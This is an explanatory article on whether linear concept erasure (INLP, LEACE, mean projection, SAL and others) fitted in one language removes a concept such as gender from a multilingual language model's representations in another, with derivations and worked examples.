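# Cross-lingual concept erasure: does removing a concept's linear subspace in one language remove it in others?

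## What the test asks and the background it needs

Cross-lingual concept erasure is an experiment on multilingual language models. Researchers use text in one language to find the part of the model's internal vectors that encodes a property of the text, such as whether a biography describes a woman or a man. They then delete that part from the vectors for text in another language and check whether a classifier can still recover the property.

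Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models*, studied multilingual BERT, an early and much-studied model of its kind. They found that a gender classifier trained on biographies in one language works well on biographies in another. Yet when they removed gender using one language's data, a classifier could still predict it in the other language almost as well as before. The experiment is interesting because these results seem at first to conflict.

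### Multilingual models and their representations

A multilingual model is a single neural network trained on text in many languages. Multilingual BERT has 12 layers and was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (Pires, Schlinger and Garrette, 2019) explains that these languages share one vocabulary of word pieces, that no marker identifies the language of the input, and that training does not explicitly push a sentence and its translation toward similar vectors. Newer models follow the same broad plan at larger scale. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes one that covers the 24 official languages of the European Union and 11 more.

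Multilingual BERT's training did not explicitly require its representations of different languages to overlap, but some overlap clearly arose. When Pires and colleagues trained the model to tag parts of speech using only labelled Urdu, it tagged Hindi, which has a different script, with 91% accuracy. Accuracy was only 49% when they trained it on English and tested it on Japanese.

The model cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each one a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer then computes a new vector for each token from the vectors in the layer below, so in the upper layers the vector for "doctor" also reflects the words around it. A token's representation at a given layer is the vector that layer computes for it. In XLM-R, a later model trained on 100 languages, a representation has 768 numbers and can be thought of as a point in a 768-dimensional space.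 Text in every language is represented in that same space.

Many concepts belong to a whole sentence or paragraph, which calls for one vector per text. The usual way to get it is mean pooling. If a text has n tokens with representations h₁ to hₙ at some layer, its vector is

v = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n.

Gonen and colleagues averaged the last layer's vectors over all the tokens in a biography. Pires and colleagues averaged at every layer and left out the two special markers that BERT adds around a text. Averaging is crude, since a clue in one token of a hundred shrinks to a hundredth of its size. It probably loses less information than this suggests, because the layers have already spread information from each token to its neighbours. For concepts that apply to single words, such as part of speech, researchers keep one vector per word instead.

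In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) studied 88 languages in XLM-R. Each language's vectors form a cloud with its own centre, and the offset between centres carries information such as vocabulary: adding the difference between two centres to the vectors makes the model predict many more words of the second language. With the centres subtracted, the clouds looked much alike. In layers six to eleven, the average gap between two languages was smaller than the gap a five-degree rotation would produce. Chang and colleagues also identified axes that encode part of speech in the same way across languages. These results give some reason to expect languages to share concept subspaces, but they don't settle the matter for any one concept, because two clouds can have nearly the same overall shape while a particular distinction, such as female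 versus male, runs through them in different directions.

### Linear probes and the majority baseline

Researchers test whether representations carry a concept by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept's label from a representation. The simplest kind is a linear probe. For a concept with two values, it has a weight vector w and a number b, and it predicts one label if w · h + b is positive for a representation h and the other label otherwise. The vector w is the probe's direction, and the prediction depends on whether h extends far enough along that direction to pass a threshold set by b.

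Suppose representations had only two coordinates, with all English biographies of women at (1, 0) and all those of men at (−1, 0). A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 predicts "woman" whenever the first coordinate is greater than zero. It labels every biography correctly and ignores the second coordinate.

A probe's accuracy means little by itself. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low. The minimum comparison is the majority-class baseline, the score of a classifier that always gives the most common label. In the biographies that Gonen and colleagues collected, 71.5% of the French ones describe men, compared with 53.7% of the English ones. A gender probe with 72% accuracy has therefore learned almost nothing from the French representations, while the same score in English would show that the representations contain a good deal of gender information.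 *LEACE* (2023), which introduced one of the erasure methods, formalizes this standard by defining a concept as linearly erased when no linear probe can do better than a constant guess.

One reason to prefer linear probes is that a more flexible classifier can memorise its training examples, and then its score reflects the classifier more than the representation. Belinkov describes John Hewitt and Percy Liang's check for this, in which the probe has to learn randomly assigned labels. Linear probes tended to do much better on the real labels than on the random ones, and non-linear probes showed less of a gap. However, a linear test only shows whether a linear probe can find a concept, and a non-linear probe may still find one that no linear probe can.

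### The test, step by step

Researchers use labelled data in the source language to find the concept, then measure the effect of removing it in the target language.

1. Collect text in the source language with a label for the concept on each example, run it through the model and keep the representations.
2. Find the concept subspace, meaning the set of directions from which linear probes can read the concept. There are often many, because after the removal of the best direction a new probe tends to find another, weaker one.
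3. Take representations of text in the target language and project them so that nothing remains along those directions. For a single direction w, each h becomes h′ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w.
4. Train a new probe for the same concept on the projected target-language representations.
5. Compare its accuracy on unseen examples with the majority baseline in the target language, and with the accuracy of a probe trained there before the projection.

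In the toy example, the projection sends both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (0, 0), so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can separate the women's biographies from the men's.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong because the original source-language probe cannot check the erasure. The projection removes the direction that probe uses, so its output is b for every input and its accuracy falls to that of a constant guess, even if other directions still encode the concept. Only a probe trained after the projection can find those directions and show what survives.

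The erasure does not need labels in the target language, which makes the procedure attractive where labels are scarce, but checking whether it worked requires labelled target text for the new probe. Shao, Ziser and colleagues (2025) set up the problem more generally in *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure*, with a group of source languages and a group of target languages that may overlap. The hardest version of the test uses a held-out language, meaning a target language that contributed no data to the erasure.

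Interpreting the result requires two more measurements. The first is whether the projection brings a new probe down to the baseline in the source language. If it doesn't, a failure in the target language may only mean that the method works poorly everywhere. The second is whether the projection preserves other information. Setting every vector to zero would erase gender in all languages, which is why Gonen and colleagues also measured how well a classifier could predict each person's profession after the projection.

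### Two kinds of transfer, three possible pictures

Probe transfer means that a probe trained in the source language predicts the concept in the target language without retraining. Erasure transfer means that a projection learned in the source language makes the concept undecodable in the target language. Probe transfer requires one good direction that works in both languages, whereas erasure transfer requires the projection to remove every direction that carries the concept in the target language. Otherwise, a new probe will use the directions that remain.

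The outcome depends on how the model lays out the concept. With a shared encoding, both languages encode it along the same directions. With a parallel encoding, each language encodes the same concept along directions of its own. With partial sharing, some directions are common to the languages and others belong to one of them. The toy example can represent all of these. Keep English as it was, let half of the French biographies describe women, and place the French points in different positions:

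| Picture | French women and men | English probe applied to French | New French probe after English erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared encoding | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 100% | 50%, the baseline |
| Parallel encoding | (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 50%, the baseline | 100% |
| Partial sharing | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 100% | 100% |

Partial sharing reproduces the puzzle from multilingual BERT. The English probe uses the first coordinate and works well on French. The English erasure deletes that coordinate, but a new French probe can still use the second one. Gonen and colleagues reached this explanation by comparing the gender directions of English, French and Spanish.

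Erasure can also transfer when a probe does not. This could happen because of the separate centres that Chang and colleagues found. If the French points sat at (6, 0) and (4, 0), the English probe would classify everyone as a woman, because its direction would be right but its threshold wrong. Erasure would still succeed, because the projection deletes the first coordinate whatever its value. It could also happen for concepts with many values. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2026) examined a small model that learned modular addition in two artificial languages. The answers in both languages occupied closely overlapping subspaces, but the vectors for corresponding numbers were unrelated. There one would expect erasure to transfer and a probe to fail, the reverse of the gender result. A poor score for probe transfer is therefore weak evidence of a parallel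 encoding, at least until someone has corrected for the offset between languages.

### Why people run it

The practical motive is fairness. For example, a classifier that screens job applicants should not rely on gender, and one way to prevent that is to remove gender from the representations it receives. Most removal methods need texts labeled with the protected attributes of their writers or subjects. Shao and colleagues note that such labels are hard to obtain at scale and that most fairness studies have therefore used only English data. If erasure transferred, English labels would be enough to debias a language that has none. If it transfers only in part, a developer who applies an English projection without testing the other language could believe gender is gone when a simple classifier can still detect it.

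The scientific motive is to learn whether multilingual training leads a model to reuse one representation of a concept across languages or to learn it again for each. Probe transfer shows that languages have something in common. Erasure transfer is a stricter test because it also shows whether any of the concept remains after the shared part is removed. The question remains open for current models. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, studied it for noun meanings in a smaller EuroLLM model. They took the internal vectors for "mill" from prompts that translate between, for example, Spanish and English, and inserted them while the model was translating "skirt" from Estonian into French. This should make the model produce the French word for "mill" only if the vectors do not depend on the language. They found that spaces shared across languages emerge early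 in training, and that some languages align with them better than others.

### Decodable and used

Everything above concerns information that a probe can decode from a representation, but the model may never use that information. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) showed this with English BERT. A linear probe on the last layer could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, against a majority baseline of 59%. Erasing that information left the model's word-prediction accuracy unchanged at about 94%. Erasing coarse part-of-speech categories, which a probe also decodes easily, cut word-prediction accuracy to 62%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%.

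A model may use information even if erasing it leaves behaviour unchanged, because a second copy or another pathway may fill the gap (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Whether the model uses the information can also depend on the layer. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) projected out the direction that best separates English from Chinese in the multilingual model Qwen 3.5-2B. Doing this in the early and middle layers left the share of Chinese characters in answers to Chinese prompts at 89%, while doing it in the final layer reduced the share to 18%.

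## How linear erasure methods find and remove a concept

Different methods find concept subspaces of very different sizes. Gonen and colleagues deleted 100 directions to remove gender from multilingual BERT's representations of one language. LEACE, which came a year later, deletes one direction for a concept with two values. This difference comes from how each method chooses its directions, and it affects how to interpret cases where erasure fails to transfer to other languages.

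### INLP: train, project, repeat

Gonen and colleagues used Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. INLP starts from a linear classifier, written as a matrix W with one row per class, or a single row for a two-valued concept. The classifier scores a representation h by computing Wh. The rowspace of W is the set of vectors formed by scaling and adding its rows, and the nullspace is the set of vectors v for which Wv = 0. The two spaces are perpendicular and together span the whole space, so h is the sum of a rowspace part and a nullspace part. Only the rowspace part affects the scores. Subtracting it projects h onto the nullspace, and the classifier then gives every example the same score.

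INLP repeats this until nothing is left to find:

1. Train a linear classifier for the concept on the representations.
2. Project the representations onto that classifier's nullspace.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected representations and project again.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than the majority baseline.

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that each new classifier is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and that the steps combine into a single projection onto the intersection of the classifiers' nullspaces. For a binary concept, each round therefore deletes one direction. The rowspaces of all the classifiers together span the concept subspace.

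Erasing a concept can take many rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 to reduce a gender classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3% on vectors from GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector. They trained 300 classifiers to remove gender from English BERT's 768-coordinate representations of biographies.

Their explanation is that text encodes gender in many subtle ways. To support this, they deleted ten directions built by hand from word pairs such as "she" and "he", and a classifier still reached 80.7%. Deleting ten directions learned by INLP lowered this to 54.4%. This is good evidence that learned directions work better than hand-picked ones, but weaker evidence that gender spans dozens of directions, because the number of directions found also depends on the classifier.

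Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) made this point in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. INLP usually trains a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. Only the examples at the edge of the gap determine the classifier's direction, so the spread of the other examples may not affect it.

Suppose representations have two coordinates, with two biographies of women at (1, 0) and (1, 2) and two of men at (−1, 0) and (−1, −2). The widest gap between the women and the men is along the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves the women at 0 and 2 and the men at 0 and −2. A new probe can still classify three of the four correctly, so INLP needs a second round, which deletes the only coordinate left.

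We can instead delete the direction that joins the class means, (1, 1) for the women and (−1, −1) for the men. This moves one woman and one man to (0.5, −0.5) and the other two to (−0.5, 0.5), so a single deletion makes the classes identical.

This second procedure, mean projection, also needs far fewer deletions on real data. On GloVe vectors for masculine and feminine words, Haghighatkhah and colleagues reduced a gender classifier's accuracy to 50.6% with one mean projection, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach that level.

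After 35 rounds of INLP, the similarities between word vectors matched human similarity ratings better than before, with the correlation rising from 0.373 to 0.489. Most of the gain probably came from having fewer dimensions rather than from removing more traces of gender, since one mean projection followed by 34 random projections gave an average correlation of 0.478.

A 100-direction INLP subspace is probably larger than gender requires, and its later directions may differ between two languages for reasons mostly unrelated to gender.

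### The condition for linear erasure

*LEACE* gives an exact condition for when a concept is gone, as far as linear predictors are concerned. Let X be a representation with d coordinates. Let Z be its label, written as a list of k numbers with a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ has d rows and k columns, and its entry in row i and column j is the covariance between coordinate i and membership in class j. The following statements are equivalent:

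- No linear predictor b + Wx does better than the best constant predictor, on any convex loss.
- Every class has the same mean representation.
- Every entry of Σ_XZ is zero.

A loss is convex if the loss of an average of predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is convex.

The second and third statements are equivalent because of a short identity:

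Cov(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z = j) · (E[X_i | Z = j] − E[X_i]).

Since every class has some examples, the left side is zero exactly when the mean of class j equals the overall mean in coordinate i.

If all classes have the same mean, a linear predictor can't do better than the best constant predictor. Replacing every example with its class mean can't increase the predictor's loss, because the loss is convex. When the means are equal, this replacement puts every example at the same point, so the predictor gives the same output for all of them. Its loss is then at least that of the best constant predictor, and its loss on the original examples was no lower.

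Conversely, if the class means differ, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights is nonzero at the best constant predictor, so some small change to the weights lowers the loss.

Matching the class means leaves a small gap, because accuracy is not a convex loss and a linear rule can still beat chance. For example, on one coordinate, three women could be at 1 and one at −3, and three men at −1 and one at 3. Both means are 0, so logistic regression learns a weight of zero, yet the rule "positive means woman" is right for six of the eight. Outliers can defeat mean projection in this way. Haghighatkhah and colleagues, who counted misclassifications, proposed a variant that replaces the means with a multidimensional median. It has a worst-case guarantee, but computing it exactly is impractical in high dimensions.

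### LEACE

The condition makes erasure a matter of linear algebra. A map that multiplies x by a matrix A and adds a constant removes the concept exactly when AΣ_XZ = 0. Many matrices satisfy this, including the zero matrix, so LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) picks the one that changes the representations least. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X]).

- E[X] is the mean of all the representations in the data that supply the fit.
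- W is the whitening matrix, a different matrix from the classifier weights above. It equals (Σ_XX^(1/2))⁺, where Σ_XX is the covariance matrix of the representations. Multiplying by W rescales the cloud of points so that it has equal spread in every direction.
- P is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_XZ, meaning the directions that covary with the label after whitening.
- W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, which undoes the whitening.

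LEACE centres and whitens a representation, keeps only the part related to the label, maps that part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it from the original representation. It is fast because it needs only means and covariances, and it does not need labels for new text.

The formula deletes at most k − 1 directions for a concept with k values. Every example belongs to exactly one class, so the k entries of Z sum to 1. A constant has zero covariance with anything, so the k columns of Σ_XZ sum to zero and at most k − 1 of them are independent. For gender with two labels, the formula deletes one direction. For 18 part-of-speech tags, it deletes 17, while 20 rounds of INLP delete 360.

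Earlier methods used orthogonal projections, which move each point to the nearest point with no component along the deleted directions. LEACE generally uses an oblique projection. Erasure requires only that the class means become equal, and it doesn't determine where each point lands. In the four-point example, LEACE sends both the women and the men to (0, −1) and (0, 1). The average squared distance moved is 2, compared with 2.5 for mean projection.

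On BERT's representations of English biographies, LEACE reduced gender prediction to chance by deleting one direction, while a profession classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. However, an oblique projection like LEACE's can make vectors longer. Applying LEACE at several layers in a row made some models' vectors grow until the output was no longer a number, and the researchers had to blend LEACE with an orthogonal projection to prevent this.

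### Mean projection and SAL

The theorem also shows what two simpler methods guarantee. Mean projection deletes the direction w = μ₁ − μ₀, the difference between the two class means. This makes the means equal, so the concept is linearly erased. For n classes, it deletes n − 1 differences. For example, to erase the distinction between masculine, feminine and neutral words, Haghighatkhah and colleagues deleted the differences between the neutral mean and each of the other two. This reduced a three-way classifier's accuracy to 34.2%, close to chance.

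Spectral Attribute Removal (SAL), which Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) presented in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, applies singular value decomposition directly to the cross-covariance matrix, factoring it as UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions in representation space, ordered by how strongly they covary with the label, and the singular values on the diagonal of Σ measure that strength. SAL removes the first k of these directions and keeps the rest. Shao and colleagues choose the smallest k for which the ratio of the largest singular value to the (k+1)th exceeds a set threshold.

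If k equals the rank of the cross-covariance matrix, SAL deletes the matrix's entire column space and the concept is linearly erased. A smaller k does not guarantee this. On GloVe vectors, a gender classifier still had perfect accuracy after SAL deleted one direction, and its accuracy fell to 50.2% after SAL deleted two. This is odd because erasing a two-valued concept should require deleting only one direction. The most likely explanation is that the computation did not subtract the overall mean, so the first direction captured what all the words had in common. For a two-valued concept with centred data, SAL and mean projection are the same method.

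SAL is fast and needs fairly few labels. It found the projection for BERT's representations of biographies in 0.35 seconds, while INLP took 35 minutes. In a test on tweets, Shao and colleagues used 5,000 examples to remove information about the writer's ethnicity. A sentiment classifier's accuracy stayed at 71–76% after SAL but fell to 57–59% after INLP.

### SentenceDebias

SentenceDebias starts from words with a known meaning instead of labelled texts. Liang, Li and colleagues (2020) described it in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*. For gender, they list word pairs such as "man" and "woman", find natural sentences that contain one of the words, and make a second copy of each sentence with the other word in its place. They run both copies through the model and centre the resulting vectors. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies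 most, then supplies the first k directions v₁ to v_k. The method subtracts the part of each new representation h that lies along them:

h′ = h − (h · v₁)v₁ − … − (h · v_k)v_k.

This guarantees that h′ has no component along those k directions, but the concept may remain. Principal components are the directions of greatest variance, and the variation between paired sentences can be large in directions that have little to do with the average difference between the classes. If part of that average difference lies outside the span of the k components, the class means still differ and a linear probe can still find the concept.

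Liang and colleagues evaluated SentenceDebias with association tests rather than a new probe trained after erasure. These tests check, for example, whether male names are closer than female names to career words. The average size of the association in BERT fell from 0.354 to 0.256, where zero means no bias. On one test, the association reversed direction and grew stronger, from 0.108 to −0.437. The researchers wrote that the method does not remove all the bias they measured, and that such tests can detect bias but can't show that it is absent. A SentenceDebias result in a second language is therefore hard to compare with one from a new probe.

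### Amnesic probing and its controls

Elazar and colleagues used amnesic probing to test what information BERT uses. It erases a concept from the model's vectors, passes them through the rest of the model, and measures how much worse the model predicts words. Removing almost any information worsens these predictions, so the result depends on how precisely the erasure method removes its target.

Two controls test whether a drop in performance after erasure comes from losing the property. The information control deletes the same number of random directions. If that does as much damage as the targeted deletion, the drop is not evidence about the property. The selectivity control adds the true labels back to the erased vectors. If performance recovers, the missing labels were the main cause of the drop, and if it doesn't, the method has also removed other information.

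Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) ran both controls on three methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They removed three grammatical properties from English BERT's representations: a word's dependency relation (its role in the sentence, with 41 labels), fine part of speech (45 labels) and coarse part of speech (12 labels). Before any erasure, the model predicted 94.1% of words correctly. This score is high because the word to be predicted was visible in the input.

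| Property and method | Directions deleted | Word prediction after erasure | After the same number of random deletions | With true labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation, INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% | 87.1% |
| Dependency relation, mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| Dependency relation, LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% | 96.6% |
| Fine part of speech, INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% | 92.2% |
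| Fine part of speech, mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% | 96.8% |
| Fine part of speech, LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| Coarse part of speech, INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% | 96.6% |
| Coarse part of speech, mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| Coarse part of speech, LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% | 96.8% |

INLP failed the information control for two of the three properties because random deletions did more damage than targeted ones. INLP had deleted most of the space. For dependency relations, it reduced the number of independent dimensions in the data from 739 to 110. With mean projection and LEACE, targeted deletions clearly did damage, while random ones did little. The same pattern held when the researchers hid the word to be predicted, which lowered the starting accuracy to 57.0%.

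Mean projection hurt word prediction by 3 to 7 points more than LEACE did on all three properties. In this setup both methods remove the same differences between class means, so the extra loss is probably a side effect of the orthogonal projection.

The selectivity column needs more caution because adding labels required a different output layer, and every method's accuracy with that layer was below 6% before the labels were added. The column's figures can be compared across methods, but not with the rest of the table. Even so, INLP recovered least, most visibly on dependency relations.

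Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reported a single run of each experiment, and INLP in particular varies between runs. Elazar and colleagues had found that deleting fine part of speech with INLP did much more harm than random deletions (12.3% against 56.5%). Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found the reverse, because INLP needed more rounds. The large differences between INLP and the other two methods look reliable, but the smaller ones between mean projection and LEACE are less certain.

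### What the guarantee leaves out

These methods' guarantees cover only linear predictors. A small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender from GloVe vectors with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP, and with 81.6% accuracy after mean projection. Nonlinear classifiers could also still predict gender after Shao and colleagues deleted 30 directions with SAL. *LEACE* notes that when a logistic regression is trained on erased vectors, a second linear classifier can sometimes recover the concept from its output probabilities, because turning scores into probabilities is nonlinear. Some methods, including a kernel version of SAL, target nonlinear information, but an eraser built against one type of nonlinear classifier often fails against another.

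The guarantees also hold only for the data used to compute the means, or for new data from the same distribution. Ravfogel and colleagues state this assumption for INLP, and it also applies to the closed-form methods, which estimate means and covariances from a sample. In the 2025 comparison, probes for dependency relations reached 14.3% accuracy after both mean projection and LEACE, slightly above the majority baseline of 11.4%. Differences between the fitting and test sentences could explain this, as could the difference between accuracy and convex loss.

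The guarantee can also fail on a subset of the data. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender may be undetectable across all biographies but still detectable among nurses, because equal means over a whole collection don't imply equal means within each profession. To address this, they train each round's classifier on one randomly chosen profession.

Erasure also removes whatever correlates with the label in the data. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the example of an invented language sample in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The verb then reveals the number, so removing all information about number would also mean removing information about which verb was used. In real biographies, nurses are more often women, so the difference between the class means for gender will include some of what distinguishes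 nurses from other people.

Both the means and these correlations can differ in a second language. Fitting on English makes the means for women and men equal in English, but not necessarily in French.

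## When removal in one language should work in another

The theorem in *LEACE* that gives the condition for linear erasure also determines when an eraser fitted on English works in French. The extension to two languages below is deduced from this theorem and is not a published result about language models. The accuracies in the examples are calculated, not measured.

### The transfer condition

To erase a concept in a language, the matrix A must send every column of that language's cross-covariance matrix to zero. Suppose we fit A on the source language and apply it to the target language.

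1. Column j of the target's cross-covariance matrix is P(Z = j)(μ_j − μ), where μ_j is the target mean of class j and μ is the mean of all target representations.
2. Because μ is a weighted average of the class means, these columns span the same directions as the differences between class means, μ_i − μ_j.
3. Steps 1 and 2 also hold in the source language. LEACE fitted there sends to zero every vector in the span of the source's class-mean differences, and no others.
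4. The source eraser therefore works in the target language exactly when every difference between target class means lies in the span of the differences between source class means.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved a similar condition for subgroups of images. When LEACE is fitted on a whole collection, it makes a subgroup's class means equal only if their difference lies along the direction LEACE deletes.

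For a two-valued concept, each language has one difference vector, and the condition is that the two vectors are parallel. The terminology is confusing because a shared encoding produces parallel vectors, while a "parallel" encoding does not.

The distance between the two languages' centres does not affect erasure, as with the shifted French points in the toy example, and neither does class balance. Erasure also still works if French separates women from men twice as widely as English does, as long as the separation is along the same line.

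For a two-valued concept, LEACE and mean projection delete the same line and differ only in where they put the remaining points, which a retrained probe can compensate for. He et al. note that unregularized linear models, when retrained to optimality, make identical predictions after any two projections that delete the same directions. So if LEACE fails to transfer between two languages, mean projection should fail by about the same amount.

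### Two Gaussian classes

Real difference vectors are never exactly parallel, so we need to know how much mismatch erasure can tolerate. Suppose the target-language representations of women and of men each follow a Gaussian distribution with identity covariance, meaning a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Suppose also that the class means are D = 5 apart and the classes are equally common. Let θ be the angle between the target's difference vector and the source's. Assume the source classes also have identity covariance, so the source probe points along the source's difference vector.

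A probe with a weight vector of length 1 turns each representation into one score. Within each class the scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the two class averages differ by D cos θ, where θ is the angle between the probe and the target's difference vector. If the threshold is halfway between the averages, the probe makes a mistake only when noise pushes a score more than half that gap in the wrong direction. Its accuracy is therefore Φ(D cos θ / 2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. *High dimensional gaussian classification* (Girard, 2008) gives the general formula for any linear rule when the two classes have the same covariance. Girard's classifier points in the wrong direction because its training data are limited, while the probe here does so because it comes from another language.

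This gives three accuracies:

- The target's own probe gets Φ(D / 2).
- The source probe gets Φ(D cos θ / 2), once we recentre its threshold to the midpoint of the target's class means.
- A new target probe, trained after source-language erasure, gets Φ(D sin θ / 2). The projection deletes the part of the target's difference vector that lies along the source's, and what remains has length D sin θ.

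Gonen and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.777 between the first gender classifiers for English and French in multilingual BERT. With that value, the target's own probe gets 99.4%, the source probe gets 97.4%, and a new probe gets 94.2% after erasure. Other cosines give these results:

| Cosine | Angle | Source probe, recentred | New probe after source erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 50.0% | 99.4% |
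| 0.5 | 60° | 89.4% | 98.5% |
| 0.777 | 39° | 97.4% | 94.2% |
| 0.95 | 18° | 99.1% | 78.2% |
| 0.99 | 8° | 99.3% | 63.8% |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 99.4% | 54.5% |
| 1 | 0° | 99.4% | 50.0% |

Erasure transfer requires much closer alignment between the two languages' concept directions than probe transfer does. The source-language probe stays above 90% accuracy until the angle between the directions reaches about 59 degrees, but the angle must be below 3 degrees for erasure to bring a newly trained probe down to 55%. High probe-transfer accuracy is therefore very weak evidence that erasure will transfer.

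The source probe's accuracy depends heavily on recentring. If the target language's centre is 2 units further along the source direction than the centre used to set the threshold, the source probe misclassifies about half of one class, and its accuracy at cosine 0.777 falls from 97.4% to about 74%. The new probe's accuracy stays at 94.2%.

The tolerance also depends on how strongly the model encodes the concept. At a cosine of 0.95, a new probe reaches 62% accuracy after erasure if the class means are 2 standard deviations apart, and 94% if they are 10 apart. Probes easily detect gender in biographies, so it is a demanding test of transfer.

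INLP deletes many more directions, which could cover the mismatch, but the extra directions help little if they are unrelated to the target's difference vector. Suppose we delete the source's difference vector and 99 random directions from a 768-dimensional space. The random directions remove about 13% of the squared length of what remains of the target's difference vector. If the cosine between the two difference vectors is 0.777, a new probe still reaches about 93% accuracy.

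Two complications make real cases harder than the table suggests. The first is that real clouds are not round. Suppose the target's difference vector is (5, 0.5) and the source's is (5, 0), so the cosine is 0.995. Erasing the source's direction leaves a gap of 0.5 between the target's classes. If the standard deviation within each class is 1 along the first coordinate and 0.1 along the second, that gap is five standard deviations wide, and a new probe gets 99.4%. With round clouds, where the standard deviation is 1 along both coordinates, it would get about 60%. This is why Girard measures the angle after rescaling by the covariance. With that adjustment, the formulas hold for any covariance that both classes in both languages share. Without it, the cosine between the two difference vectors can make erasure seem much more likely to transfer than it is.

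The other complication is sampling noise. He and colleagues show that, for a strongly encoded concept, the squared size of the mean difference remaining on new data grows with the ratio of coordinates to fitting examples. With 768 coordinates, 5,000 examples split equally between the classes, and class means 5 apart, the estimated direction is off by about 9 degrees, and an ideal new probe would score about 65% on fresh text even in the source language. With 100,000 examples it would score 53%. A target-language score of 65% after erasure may therefore reflect a small fitting sample rather than a difference between languages, so it is worth testing the source language on fresh text too.

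### Concepts with more than two values

With three or more classes, two languages can use the same span and place the classes differently within it. Suppose the class means for part of speech have these coordinates:

| | Noun | Verb | Adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (0, 2) | (−2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| French | (−2, −1) | (2, −1) | (0, 2) |

An English probe would mislabel almost every French word, calling nouns verbs, verbs adjectives and adjectives nouns. But the English and French class means span the same plane. Deleting that plane makes the three French class means equal, so the English erasure also fully removes the concept in French.

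Something similar can happen with a two-valued concept, but only as a reversal. If the target's difference vector points in exactly the opposite direction to the source's, erasure transfers, but the source probe has only 0.6% accuracy in the Gaussian example. This is easy to spot because swapping the labels gives 99.4%. Many classes can be rearranged in many ways, and a probe's score may look like chance. This happened in the modular-addition models that Riemenschneider and Frank trained, where classifiers trained in one language stayed at chance in the other.

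Erasure can also transfer in only one direction. Suppose the English means for negative, neutral and positive reviews are (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), which all lie on one line, while the French means are (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). English erasure deletes only the first coordinate, so a French probe can still pick out neutral reviews by the second. French erasure deletes both coordinates and so removes sentiment from English too. This asymmetry can't arise for a two-valued concept that both languages encode, because each language then has a single vector between its two class means, and the two vectors are either parallel or not.

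The condition must hold for every class. Suppose English erasure merges all the French part-of-speech classes except prepositions, which make up 10% of the words. A new probe would guess the most common class for every other word and score at most 10 points above the majority baseline. Erasure would look nearly complete despite failing entirely for prepositions, so it helps to check accuracy for each class. The same problem can arise if the English sample contains no examples of some class. The fit then doesn't account for that class's mean, and the French mean for it may lie well outside the span.

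### Why pooling languages can fail

One possible remedy is to fit a single eraser on data from several languages. For a two-valued concept, this still deletes only one direction, because the pooled cross-covariance matrix has rank 1. Shao and colleagues point out that this direction need not match the concept's direction in any single language, so a linear classifier may still find the concept within each one.

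The law of total covariance, which splits a covariance into a part within groups and a part between them, gives the pooled direction exactly. He and colleagues use it for images grouped by diagnosis, and the algebra is the same if we group texts by language. Let q be the share of French texts in the pool, and let ρ_E and ρ_F be the shares of men in the English and French texts. Let δ_E and δ_F be the difference vectors (men's mean minus women's), and let μ_E and μ_F be the means of all the representations in each language. The pooled covariance between the representations and the label "man" is

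(1 − q) ρ_E(1 − ρ_E) δ_E + q ρ_F(1 − ρ_F) δ_F + q(1 − q)(ρ_F − ρ_E)(μ_F − μ_E).

The first two terms are a weighted average of the languages' difference vectors. The last is the between-language term, which is zero if both languages have the same class balance.

Suppose first that both languages have the same number of texts, with equal numbers of women and men, and that their difference vectors have length 5 and cosine 0.777. The pooled direction then lies halfway between the two vectors, about 19.5 degrees from each, and after it is erased a new probe gets about 80% in both languages. Erasing only the English direction would give 50% in English and 94% in French, so pooling improves erasure in French but weakens it in English. If the two difference vectors were perpendicular, a new probe would get 96% in both languages after pooled erasure.

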